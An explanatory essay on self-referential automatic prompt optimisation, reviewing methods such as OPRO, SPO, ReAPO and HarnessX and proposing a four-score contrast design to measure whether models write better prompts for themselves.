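# When one language model writes, runs and judges its own prompts: how to evaluate the result fairly

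## The optimisation loop and the roles one model can fill

Automatic prompt optimisation methods search for better instructions to give a large language model. A prompt is the text placed before the input. It describes the task, sets rules for the answer's format and sometimes includes a few worked examples. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), but it can have a large and hard-to-predict effect on accuracy. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* using GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. With Google's PaLM 2-L, the prompt "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% correct answers and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%. A blend of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", gave 49.4%.

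Nobody would predict 49.4 from the other two numbers, so it makes sense to try many prompts and measure the results. A language model can write the candidate prompts because they are ordinary text.

The task model carries out the task using a candidate prompt, and the meta-model proposes or rewrites prompts. If the task has an answer key, a few lines of code can score the outputs. For tasks without one, such as essay writing, researchers use a judge, which is a model that scores or compares outputs. The search starts from a seed prompt, the unoptimised prompt that somebody wrote first. The setup is self-referential when one model is both task model and meta-model, and sometimes judge as well.

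Names for these roles vary across the literature, and the term "scorer LLM" can mislead. Yang and colleagues use it for the task model because running that model on examples produces the score, but the model doesn't judge the answers.

Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, write the goal of the search as

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\sigma(y, \Phi(p,x))\big]$$

Here $\Phi(p,x)$ is the task model's output for input $x$ under prompt $p$, $y$ is the right answer, and $\sigma$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Nobody has every possible input, so in practice the search maximises the mean over a finite data set $D$ of $n$ examples:

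$$f_D(p) = \frac{\sigma(y_1, \Phi(p, x_1)) + \dots + \sigma(y_n, \Phi(p, x_n))}{n}$$

With this $\sigma$, that is plain accuracy. The meta-model appears in neither formula. It affects which prompts enter the search but not how a given prompt scores. So under an answer key, sharing one model can only narrow or bias the pool of candidates. Once a judge replaces $\sigma$, the shared model is part of the quantity the search maximises, which is a different and worse problem.

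The data are split into three sets. The meta-model works from failures on the training examples, the search uses the validation examples to pick the winning candidate, and the test examples are used only for one measurement at the end. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the meta-model never receives the validation inputs or outputs. Those examples still affect which candidate is chosen, so the final measurement needs a separate test set.

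### One run, step by step

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared four ways of prompting on six benchmarks. One was an automatic optimiser modelled on PE2, an earlier method whose code was not public. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filled both roles. In one of the benchmarks, Navigate, the model must decide whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. The smallest configuration used 100 examples for optimisation, 50 for training and 50 for validation, and a separate 200 for the test.

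1. The researchers write the seed prompt. For Navigate it tells the model to answer with "True" or "False" and nothing else.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers the 50 training questions under that prompt, each in a separate request.
3. Code checks the answers against the key and collects the wrong ones.
4. The program assembles a meta-prompt, the text that goes to the meta-model. It holds the current prompt, the failed examples, and an instruction to analyse the failures and revise the prompt while preserving the task and the output format.
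5. GPT-4o-mini receives the meta-prompt and writes several revised prompts.
6. GPT-4o-mini answers the 50 validation questions under each revision.
7. The revisions with the best validation accuracy survive, and the loop returns to step 2, for three rounds at most.
8. GPT-4o-mini answers the 200 test questions under the final winner.

The two roles use the same weights but share no memory, so at step 5 the model's only record of its answers from step 2 is what the meta-prompt contains. If GPT-4o-mini misreads a certain kind of question at step 2, it has to diagnose that misreading at step 5 with the same weights. A shared blind spot, an error that the model makes in one role and fails to detect in another, would enter at step 5.

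The optimiser did not help. Across the six benchmarks, the seed prompts averaged 74.50%, while the optimised prompts averaged 74.08%, 74.25% and 74.00% with 100, 200 and 300 examples. Those deficits amount to only three to six of the 1,200 test questions, so the fair reading is that optimisation made no difference. The largest gain on any benchmark was on Navigate with 100 examples, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.0%, or five more correct answers out of 200. That gain disappeared with 200 or 300 examples. Krazius and colleagues point to the limit of three rounds and warn against generalising to other optimisers. GPT-4o-mini was also the meta-model in every run, so these results don't show whether another meta-model would have found better prompts.

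### How the methods developed

The optimisation loop is recent, and one model filled several of its roles from early on. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gives a model a handful of input–output pairs, asks which instruction would have produced them, scores the suggestions on the task model and keeps the best. The model does not see failed answers when it proposes instructions. On 24 small language tasks, the resulting prompts averaged 0.810 (an interquartile mean, which drops the extremes), against 0.749 for human-written ones. Generating variations of the best candidates added little after the third round. The researchers presented using a single model for the entire search as an advance over older systems, which needed a specialised model for each component.

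In 2023, Yang and colleagues made the loop cumulative with a method called OPRO and coined the term "meta-prompt". Their meta-prompt contains the 20 best prompts so far, listed from worst to best with their training accuracies, and three sample questions. At each step, the meta-model writes eight new prompts. They state that the two models "can be the same or different", and they tried both. With PaLM 2-L in both roles, the search began from an empty prompt and the prompt "The answer is", which each scored about 33% on the training sample. The best instruction from this search, "Break this down.", scored 79.9% on the test set.

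PaLM 2-L-IT wrote OPRO's most quoted prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which scored 80.2%. PaLM 2-L-IT is a version of the task model with further training to follow instructions. The two have different weights but share most of their training, so it is unclear whether they count as the same model. A careful report of a self-referential setup therefore gives the exact version used in each role.

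*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), which appeared the same month as OPRO, kept a population of 50 candidates and had them compete in pairs, with a mutated copy of each winner overwriting the loser. *Instances Need More Care* (Srivastava, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave the roles separate labels, "task LLM" and "meta LLM", even though GPT-4 filled both in the main runs, again in different versions. Its system, PROMPTED, rewrites the prompt for each test input, whereas the other methods look for one prompt per task. Separate labels are useful even when one model fills both roles, because they make it obvious that a different model could fill either one.

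Newer loops give the meta-model more information. In *GEPA* (2025), it receives traces of what the task model did, along with written feedback. The search also keeps any candidate that is best on at least one validation example, even if its average is mediocre, so that later revisions can build on a useful trick it contains.

### Three degrees of self-reference

In the mildest case, the roles share only model weights. The same model answers the questions and rewrites the prompt, but its answers are scored against an answer key, as in the GPT-4o-mini loop above.

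With self-judging, the search for a better prompt no longer needs an answer key. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPO, a method that uses three questions without reference answers. The task model answers them under the best prompt so far and under a revision. A judge compares the two sets of answers in four randomised rounds, and if the revision wins, it becomes the new best prompt. SPO allows one model to rewrite the prompts, answer the questions and judge the answers, but doesn't require it. In the main experiments, Claude-3.5-Sonnet or GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, while GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the answers.

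One model fills all three roles only in a side experiment on BBH-Navigate, another edition of the Navigate task. GPT-4o-mini scored 97.8 there, the best result, narrowly ahead of the 97.2 for the version in which Claude-3.5-Sonnet did the rewriting. But the same row of scores appears in two of the paper's tables, and the second table's caption names Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the meta-model, so one of the two labels is presumably wrong.

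On Navigate, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.3 in the SPO experiments before any optimisation, but only 66.5% under the seed prompt of Krazius and colleagues. The measures differ (F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, versus accuracy) and so do the samples, but a 25-point gap probably comes from the seed prompt. That prompt required a bare "True" or "False", which left no room for written reasoning, and the meta-prompt required the meta-model to preserve the output format. If so, the search could not make the largest available improvement, whichever model rewrote the prompts.

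At the strongest degree, the meta-model rewrites its own instructions. Promptbreeder pairs each task prompt $P$ with a mutation prompt $M$, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The model uses both to write a new task prompt, $P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$, where the plus sign joins the texts. It also rewrites the mutation prompts, using $M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$, where $H$ is the line "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Fernando and colleagues call this self-referential because the system improves the way it improves, not because one model fills two roles. But a human wrote $H$, and it never changes. Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) therefore conclude in *SePO* that the loop never closes.

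In the first stage of SePO, the meta-model follows its current instructions to rewrite those instructions. A rewrite scores well if it leads to task prompts that raise the task model's accuracy. The meta-model then uses the improved instructions in an ordinary prompt search on the target task. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 71.89% with a hand-written prompt, 74.94% with SePO without self-rewriting, and 76.38% with full SePO, so about two thirds of the gain needed no self-rewriting.

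Those runs used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the task model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the meta-model. A loop can therefore be closed in this sense even when the two models share no weights. "Degree" is a slightly misleading word, because whether a meta-model edits its own instructions is a separate setting from whether it is also the task model. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting the task-solving and self-modifying code into one program that can edit both, while the underlying language model stays frozen.

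| Source | Task model | Meta-model | What steered the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | answer key |
| Yang and colleagues | PaLM 2-L or text-bison | five models, including both task models | answer key |
| Fernando and colleagues | PaLM 2-L | PaLM 2-L | answer key |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the meta-model's own verdict on the output |
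| Xiang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Claude-3.5-Sonnet or GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
| Tao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | answer key |
| Krazius and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | answer key |

*Roles in the main experiments.*

### Why use one model at all?

Cost is a weak reason to use one model for several roles. Optimisation can be expensive. Zehle and colleagues estimate that EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method, needs 4 to 6 million input tokens per task (a token is a word or a piece of one), which costs roughly $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4 at 2025 prices. But most of that money goes on running candidate prompts on examples, which is the task model's work. Tao and colleagues found that the meta-model accounted for only a small share of the tokens, since it reads summarised failures and writes short prompts.

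So the saving comes from using a cheap task model, and a more expensive meta-model adds little to the cost. Xiang and colleagues paid about $0.15 per data set with Claude-3.5-Sonnet doing the rewriting. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models wrote prompts more cost-effectively, despite their higher price per token. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) reports deliberately using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write prompts for one with 8 billion. The smaller task model makes evaluation faster and keeps scores from getting close to the maximum.

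Simplicity is a better reason to use one model, because there is only one account to set up or one set of weights to host, and one version to record. Using one model also removes a variable. Krazius and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini throughout so that differences between prompting techniques would not be confused with differences between models.

The best reason, to my mind an underrated one in published set-ups, concerns knowledge.

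Suppose a strong meta-model adds a formula to the prompt that a weak task model would never have produced, and test accuracy rises. Anyone who deploys that prompt benefits from the improvement, but it is poor evidence of what the weak model can do with clearer instructions, because part of the gain comes from the stronger model. When one model fills both roles, everything in the prompt comes from either its own weights or the training examples, so no other model contributes to the gain. The model may still have memorised benchmark answers.

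### Three questions about fairness

A test score after optimisation can serve as evidence for three different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

To test whether the gain is real on new inputs, an evaluator compares the seed prompt with the winning prompt, using the same task model, on held-out examples that served neither as feedback to the meta-model nor to choose among prompts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that GEPA and a similar method, SkillOpt, both select prompts on the assumption that validation gains are informative about unseen examples. That assumption can fail whether or not the same model serves as both meta-model and task model, and a held-out test reveals the failure in either case. The OPRO figures above don't fully meet this standard, because Yang and colleagues list, for each pair of models, the instruction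 with the highest test accuracy. The 79.9% and 80.2% were therefore selected on the test set and are probably a little high.

A fair comparison of two optimisers needs the same task model, meta-model, data and budget for both. A difference in the task model alone can hide the effect of everything else. In results tabulated by Fernando and colleagues, replacing OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with PaLM 2-L raised one hand-written prompting method's score from 75.7% to 86.3% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. The same switch lowered its score from 65.4% to 50.1% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions.

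The meta-model also affects the result. *RLPE* (2026) argues that optimisation tools are only as good as the model behind them, and that researchers seldom evaluate prompting ability directly. A mediocre algorithm with a strong meta-model can beat a better algorithm whose meta-model is weak. Tao and colleagues matched the models and the number of iterations when they compared SePO with TextGrad, a rival optimiser, but SePO also had a self-rewriting stage, which cost a further $37.14 before any target task began. For another rival, MetaSPO, they reused a prompt that its developers had published, which tests that prompt more than the method.

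A self-referential setup is most misleading when comparing task models, because each model writes its own prompts. A model's score then reflects both its ability at the task and its ability to write prompts. The score may also include a pairing effect, the part that comes from the task model and meta-model being the same, beyond what its ability in each role contributes.

In the SPO side experiment, GPT-4o-mini led Claude-3-Haiku on BBH-Navigate by 91.3 to 62.2, or 29 points, without optimisation. The lead was 23 points when GPT-4o wrote the prompts for both, and 7.5 when Claude-3.5-Sonnet did, or 16 if the conflicting table has the right figures for that pairing. GPT-4o-mini stayed ahead throughout, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which third model wrote the prompts. If the two models had each written their own prompts, the experiment would have produced another figure for the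 lead, with no way to tell how much of it came from solving the task and how much from writing the prompts.

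## Choosing who rewrites the prompts: the same model or another

Suppose an experimenter optimises prompts for model A twice, once with A rewriting them and once with model B rewriting them. A scores 74% under its own prompts and 70% under B's. The gap could mean that a model writes best for itself, or that A writes better prompts than B for any task model. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because A did the task both times. If B scores 64% under A's prompts and 60% under its own, then A's prompts are worth four points more than B's on either model, and using the same model for both roles has added nothing.

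Let $S(m\to t)$ be the held-out test score of task model $t$ under the winning prompt of a search in which $m$ wrote the candidates and $t$'s scores decided among them. The pairing contrast combines four such scores:

$$C = S(A\to A)+S(B\to B)-S(B\to A)-S(A\to B)$$

Each score can be modelled as the sum of a general level, the writer's ability $w_m$, the task model's ability $s_t$ and, only when $m$ and $t$ are the same model, a pairing effect $p_m$. In $C$, the general level and the abilities cancel because each is added as often as it is subtracted, which leaves $C = p_A + p_B$. In the example above, the two abilities simply add, so $C = 74 + 60 − 70 − 64 = 0$.

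The contrast can also be positive when a model scores lower with its own prompts than with the other model's. In another invented case, A scores 74 with its own prompts and 78 with B's, while B scores 66 with its own and 60 with A's. The contrast is 74 + 66 − 78 − 60 = +2. B writes better prompts than A, by four points when A does the task and by six when B does it. Only the two-point difference between those advantages can come from pairing a model with its own prompts.

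Four scores are not enough to work out how much of those two points comes from A and how much from B. We can separate the two shares if a third model, C, also writes prompts for both A and B. Under the same additive assumption, $S(A\to A)-S(C\to A)-S(A\to B)+S(C\to B)$ equals $p_A$ alone.

The four searches need the same seed prompt, training examples, optimiser and budget. They also need native prompts, meaning that each search selects its winner by scores on the task model used in the final test. If an experimenter instead moves a prompt that won on B to A, any loss on A includes the drop in score that ordinarily comes from moving a finished prompt to another model.

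Scores near 100% can also distort the contrast. Say a strong model A scores 96% under its own prompts and 94% under B's, while a weak model B scores 70% under A's prompts and 60% under its own. The contrast is −8, which would suggest that having the same model write and run the prompts does harm. But A already scored 94% under B's prompts, so its own better prompts could add at most six points. On a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the same four scores give a contrast of −0.02. A non-zero contrast that disappears on this scale deserves some suspicion.

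### How much noise four scores carry

At 70% accuracy, a score on 300 test questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/300}$, or about 2.6 percentage points. If the four scores are independent, the contrast between them has twice that error, 5.3 points. The +2 in the invented example therefore has a 95% interval from roughly −8 to +12. Reducing the contrast's standard error to one point would take 8,400 independent questions for each of the four scores.

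The evaluator needs fewer questions for the same precision if all four combinations answer the same ones. The evaluator computes the contrast separately for each question, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and takes the standard error of the average. A question that is easy or hard for every combination then adds no noise. If every pair of the four answers to a question has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on 300 questions falls from 5.3 points to 3.7.

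Rerunning the task model on the test averages out randomness in its answers, but not luck in the search, because the same meta-model, started again, would probably write a different prompt. If the scores of winning prompts from repeated searches have a standard deviation of two points, running one search per combination gives the contrast a standard error of four points from search luck alone, however long the test is. Five searches per combination cut that to 1.8. Researchers seldom run repeated searches, though for a contrast of a few points they can matter more than extra test questions.

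*When Agents Fail* (2026) tested pairings this way on a larger grid, crossing models with harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and control flow. It compared each pairing's result with an additive prediction based on the averages for its model and its harness. To compute intervals, it resampled whole tasks, which keeps all runs of one task together. Two pairings, MiniMax with OpenCode and Kimi with Pi, beat the prediction for valid completion, with intervals that excluded zero. Those intervals apply to one pairing at a time, so with many pairings a few would exclude zero by chance. No model in the study was writing for itself, but the same design can test this if meta-models replace the harnesses and the analysis focuses on combinations in which one model fills both roles.

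### Self-optimisation when only the prompt changes

Small models could already improve their own prompts in early 2024. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi had open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters optimise their own instructions for GSM8K maths problems. The models' prompts generally beat the best of a large set of hand-written "positive thinking" messages. One of the strongest, for Llama 2 70B, framed the problems as a Star Trek adventure. The study compared these prompts with human-written ones, so it doesn't show whether another model would have written better prompts.

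The most detailed recent figures come from *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced ReAPO, an optimiser in which one agent repeatedly revises a single prompt, instead of the usual population of candidates. This agent, the meta-model, alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. In each round it runs the task model on the whole training set, opens the transcripts of up to 15 of the worst answers and compares them with the reference solutions where these exist. It then sorts the errors by type and revises the prompt. If the training score falls, it normally goes back to the earlier prompt. After five rounds (six on one benchmark), the program returns the prompt with the highest training score. ReAPO has no validation set, but it does not use the test examples at any point in the process.

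GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, did the task in the main experiments. The meta-model was GPT-4.1 Mini itself, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Seed prompt | Written by GPT-4.1 Mini | Written by GPT-5 | Written by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 39.3 | 68.5 [67.9–69.3] | 68.2 [66.9–69.3] | 69.5 [68.7–70.3] |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 43.9 | 54.3 [52.3–55.6] | 59.1 [57.9–60.3] | 58.6 [58.2–59.2] |
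| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 46.7 | 50.7 [48.7–52.7] | 54.0 [51.3–56.7] | 54.7 [50.7–58.0] |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.0 | 61.6 [59.8–63.5] | 61.8 [60.1–63.4] | 62.1 [61.1–63.2] |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 48.4 | 50.8 [50.1–51.4] | 52.0 [50.8–53.3] | 55.1 [54.4–55.8] |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.5 | 91.4 [90.3–92.4] | 93.1 [92.7–93.5] | 93.3 [92.7–94.2] |

*Test scores (%) of GPT-4.1 Mini with ReAPO: means of five runs, with 95% intervals. On PUPA, Opus received only the overall score as feedback.*

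GPT-4.1 Mini did well at rewriting its own prompts. Its rewrites raised the average score over the six benchmarks by 9.9 points, compared with 11.7 for GPT-5's and 12.6 for Opus's. HotpotQA accounts for half of GPT-4.1 Mini's gain. On the other five benchmarks, the average gain was 6.1 points with its own prompts and 8.3 with GPT-5's. GPT-5's prompts beat GPT-4.1 Mini's on five of the six benchmarks, and Opus's beat them on all six, but the intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 Mini are clearly separate only on HoVer and PUPA.

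Even those intervals are probably too narrow for this comparison. The five runs appear to re-score one finished prompt. This must be true for the rival methods in the same experiment, because Dumitrescu and colleagues reused prompts that other researchers had published. The interval widths also suggest re-scoring. If the HotpotQA interval of 67.9 to 69.3 accounted for chance in the selection of test questions, the test would need about 17,000 of them. Re-scoring a prompt also doesn't measure how much a second search would have changed the result.

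The table favours using a stronger meta-model to get the best prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini. It is little help in measuring the pairing effect, the difference it makes when GPT-4.1 Mini runs prompts it wrote itself, because the gap between the GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 columns equals GPT-5's advantage as a writer minus any such effect. If GPT-5's prompts were otherwise worth five points more, for example, a three-point pairing bonus would still leave GPT-5 two points ahead. GPT-5 may also have put its own knowledge of the benchmarks into the prompts, since it did nearly as well on the public ones without seeing individual failures.

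The PUPA results are a reason not to read much into any one swap of writer. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 Mini as the writer, the score rose from 91.4 to 93.1 with ReAPO but fell from 93.0 to 91.1 with GEPA. The prompt that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote for itself with GEPA was a published one, so its search settings may have differed. GPT-4.1 Mini also judges the answers on PUPA, which makes PUPA the least clean test of the six.

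Dumitrescu and colleagues also had two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba, optimise their own prompts. The 9-billion-parameter version raised its score from 60.2 to 67.1 on HotpotQA, from 36.9 to 57.1 on HoVer, from 63.0 to 72.0 on AIME and from 63.2 to 71.6 on LiveBench-Math. The 122-billion version went from 60.2 to 72.3 on HotpotQA, from 45.4 to 60.4 on HoVer and from 78.7 to 82.7 on AIME. So a model doesn't need to be large or proprietary to write useful prompts for itself. It does need a suitable optimiser, since with GEPA both models ended slightly below the seed prompt on AIME. Neither model wrote prompts for the other, so these runs can't separate the ability to write prompts from the ability to do the task either.

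Two business tasks have results for three of the four possible pairings of GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-9B as prompt writer and target model. Claim History requires an agent to look up past insurance denials and advise on an appeal, and Product Questions requires answers from a catalogue. Each model rewrote its own prompts, and GPT-5 also rewrote Qwen's, but nobody tested Qwen as the writer for GPT-5.

| Models A and B | Tasks | A→A | B→B | A→B | B→A |
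|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 | six public benchmarks | yes | missing | missing | yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B | three public benchmarks | yes | yes | missing | missing |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-9B | two business tasks | yes | yes | yes | missing |

*Which writer-and-task-model combinations ReAPO's experiments contain. "A→B" means that A wrote and B did the task.*

Let $x$ be the missing score, GPT-5's under Qwen's prompts. On Claim History, GPT-5 scored 80.2 under its own prompts, and Qwen scored 93.7 under its own and 87.4 under GPT-5's. The contrast is 80.2 + 93.7 − 87.4 − $x$, or 86.5 − $x$, which is positive if $x$ is below 86.5. On Product Questions, the same three scores are 92.6, 87.8 and 88.6, so the contrast is 91.8 − $x$. One of the Product Questions intervals runs from 79.7 to 95.2, so the sign of the contrast might be uncertain even if $x$ were known.

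The Claim History figure also depends on a fault unrelated to understanding the task. An early revision told the GPT-5 agent to return its answer as plain text, but the software accepted answers only through a submission tool, so some episodes ended without a scored answer. When Dumitrescu and colleagues forced a final submission, the score of the GPT-5 pairing rose from 80.2 to 94.4. They report forced-submission scores only for GPT-5 as task model, so the contrast can't be properly recalculated. Still, substituting 94.4 alone would change it to 100.7 − $x$, which is positive for any possible $x$. Because a sentence about output format moved the contrast by 14 points, all four combinations should run under a protocol that scores every answer.

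### Agent scaffolding and "model empathy"

The boldest claim for a pairing effect comes from outside the academic literature. Kevin Gu announced AutoAgent, an open-source library, in an April 2026 post that Xpod (2026) reproduces. In AutoAgent, a meta-agent improves a task agent over a day or more by reading its failures, changing it and keeping the changes that raise its benchmark score. The repository page of thirdlayer's *AutoAgent* says the meta-agent edits the task agent's tools, configuration and orchestration (the code that decides what runs when) as well as its prompts.

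Gu reports that a Claude meta-agent got better results with a Claude task agent than with a GPT one, and attributes this to "model empathy". Gu's explanation is that a meta-agent can identify how a model with the same weights goes wrong by reading its reasoning, and so can write a harness that the model can follow.

The comparison doesn't test this mechanism, though it is possible. Claude wrote the prompts in both cases and the task model changed, so Claude may have won because it was better at the task. In the notation above, the observation is $S(\text{Claude}\to\text{Claude}) > S(\text{Claude}\to\text{GPT})$, and this difference includes the gap in task ability as well as any pairing effect. The post includes neither combination with GPT as the writer, and it gives no scores for the comparison. It also omits the model versions, which matter because the explanation depends on the writer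 and task model having identical weights. *Same-model meta-task pairings outperform cross-model*, a web summary of Gu's post, nonetheless infers that using one model throughout a chain of agents may work better than mixing models.

The post also reports that Gu's team first tried a single agent that improved itself, and succeeded only after separating the meta-agent from the task agent. Shared weights were evidently not enough without separate roles. Gu also found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was a poor meta-agent, because it didn't follow the instruction to keep improving and produced task agents that stopped too early. This difference in writing ability would hurt GPT and Claude task agents alike. In a comparison of an all-Claude pair with an all-GPT pair, it could easily have been mistaken for empathy.

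Comparing gains over the seed instead of final scores would at least remove each task model's starting ability from the comparison. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) reports such gains for a similar system, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was the meta-agent for three task models. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0. The model from Opus's family gained least, which looks like evidence against empathy.

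But Sonnet started at 83.6% and could gain at most 16.4 points, while Qwen started at 53.0% and could gain 47. Dividing each agent's gain by the most it could have gained gives 68% for Sonnet, 90% for GPT-5.4 and 94% for Qwen. The order stays the same, but Qwen's result is now about 1.4 times Sonnet's instead of four times. The final scores were also close: Sonnet solved 127 of the 134 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 131 and Qwen solved 130. On other benchmarks, the correction also changes the order.

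| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.6 (same family as the meta-agent) | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +11.2 (68%) | +20.9 (90%) | +44.0 (94%) |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +16.0 (40%) | +18.0 (40%) | +13.0 (20%) |
| GAIA (research questions) | +9.7 (37%) | 0.0 (0%) | +17.1 (21%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | +10.9 (46%) | +18.2 (33%) | +18.2 (24%) |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | +5.4 (52%) | +14.5 (61%) | +1.1 (17%) |

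*Gains in points under an Opus 4.6 meta-agent, with the share of the available room in brackets.*

Measured by the share of the room for improvement that each model gained, Sonnet leads on GAIA and SWE-bench and ties on WebShop. One could cite those rows as evidence for model empathy, or ALFWorld as evidence against it. Neither measure is neutral, because raw gains favour models that start low, and comparing shares is fair only if a weak model's remaining failures are as fixable as a strong model's.

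These patterns may have little to do with model family. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 gained nothing in the main runs, which kept one harness for all tasks. When the researchers let the search keep several harnesses and send each task to the most suitable one, GPT-5.4 rose from 73.8% to 87.4% with the same meta-agent. That is above Sonnet's 83.5%, though they did not try this with Sonnet.

All these figures are also optimistic, because they come from the best round of each run, on the same tasks the meta-agent was working on, and a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. A more basic problem for the question of pairing is that none of the 15 configurations has the same model in both roles, since Opus and Sonnet are different models from one company. HarnessX therefore contains no score of the form $S(A\to A)$, and it uses only one meta-agent. Its results can suggest whether gains are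 larger when the two models come from the same family, and on these five benchmarks they aren't consistently larger.

### A matrix of writers and task models

The experiment closest to the full design covers only prompts. In *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had a model read three example questions without answers, write a strategy for each, and then use the strategies to write one general instruction for the task. They crossed prompt writers with task models on 23 reasoning tasks with 25 questions each, 575 in all.

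This method involves no search, so the writer never sees the task model's mistakes and no scores decide among candidates. A model therefore can't benefit from recognising its own errors in a transcript, and a pairing effect could come only from how it phrases instructions or which strategies it prefers. The method measures a narrower effect than $S(m\to t)$ as defined above, but selection can't favour one writer.

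GPT-4o gained 3.53 points from its own prompts, compared with a short task description and step-by-step reasoning. It gained 4.63 from prompts by Mistral Large 2 and 5.62 from prompts by Gemini 2.0 Pro, so both models wrote better prompts for GPT-4o than it wrote for itself. The contrast addresses a separate question, whether GPT-4o's prompts suited GPT-4o better than they suited other models.

The contrast can be computed from gains as well as from scores, because each task model's starting score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Chen and colleagues give numbers for three of the four gains for several pairs that include GPT-4o. The fourth can stay as an unknown $g$.

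| Partner of GPT-4o | Partner's gain from its own prompts | Crossed gain with a stated figure | Unknown gain $g$ | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 7.88 (GPT-4o writes for Llama) | Llama writes for GPT-4o | −1.05 − $g$ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.90 | 5.33 (GPT-4o writes for Llama) | Llama writes for GPT-4o | 5.10 − $g$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.48 | 3.95 (GPT-4o writes for Llama) | Llama writes for GPT-4o | 3.06 − $g$ |
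| Mistral Large 2 | 3.94 | 4.63 (Mistral writes for GPT-4o) | GPT-4o writes for Mistral | 2.84 − $g$ |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 3.10 | 5.62 (Gemini writes for GPT-4o) | GPT-4o writes for Gemini | 1.01 − $g$ |

*Gains in percentage points, calculated from the scores that Chen and colleagues report. GPT-4o's gain from its own prompts is 3.53 throughout.*

For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the contrast is 3.53 + 3.48 − 3.95 − $g$, or 3.06 − $g$, where $g$ is the number of points by which Llama's prompts raise GPT-4o's score. The contrast is positive if $g$ is less than 3.06. Chen and colleagues report that the most capable model of each series wrote prompts that helped models of other series. If that holds for this pair, $g$ is above zero and the contrast is below 3.06. For Gemini, the contrast would be below 1.01. With the smallest Llama, the contrast is positive only if that model's prompts lower GPT-4o's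 score by more than 1.05 points, which could happen because small models' prompts sometimes did harm.

At about 87% accuracy on 575 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the contrast between four scores would have a standard error of 2.8 points if they were independent. The scores share the same questions, which should reduce that error somewhat. Even so, the largest contrast that the 405B pair allows, if Llama's prompts help GPT-4o at all, is about one standard error. Each writer also produced just one prompt per task, so we can't estimate how another attempt would have turned out. The data are compatible with no pairing effect or a modest one, but are hard to reconcile with a large one between GPT-4o and the strongest models of the other series.

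Differences in writing ability are easier to find. Prompt quality followed the writer's own accuracy on the tasks more closely than its size. Mistral Small 2 gained 0.18 points from its own prompts and 8.47 from those of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Yet Flash Thinking's prompts lowered the score of its relative Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had gained 5.16 points from its own prompts. Chen and colleagues suspect that Flash Lite couldn't follow the long, many-step instructions. If so, a model's own prompts can suit it better simply because a weak model writes instructions that a weak model can follow. That benefit would appear in the contrast as an effect of pairing, although an unrelated model of similar ability might have written equally suitable prompts. Adding such a model as a third writer would separate the two explanations. Anyone who only has to deploy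 Flash Lite need only compare its own prompts with those of stronger models on validation data.

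## Checking whether the model can see its own errors

A meta-model has to identify why the task model failed before it can repair the prompt. If the task model missed a cue in the question or relied on a false claim, a meta-model with the same weights may make the same mistake. Its revision would then address something else and leave the error uncorrected.

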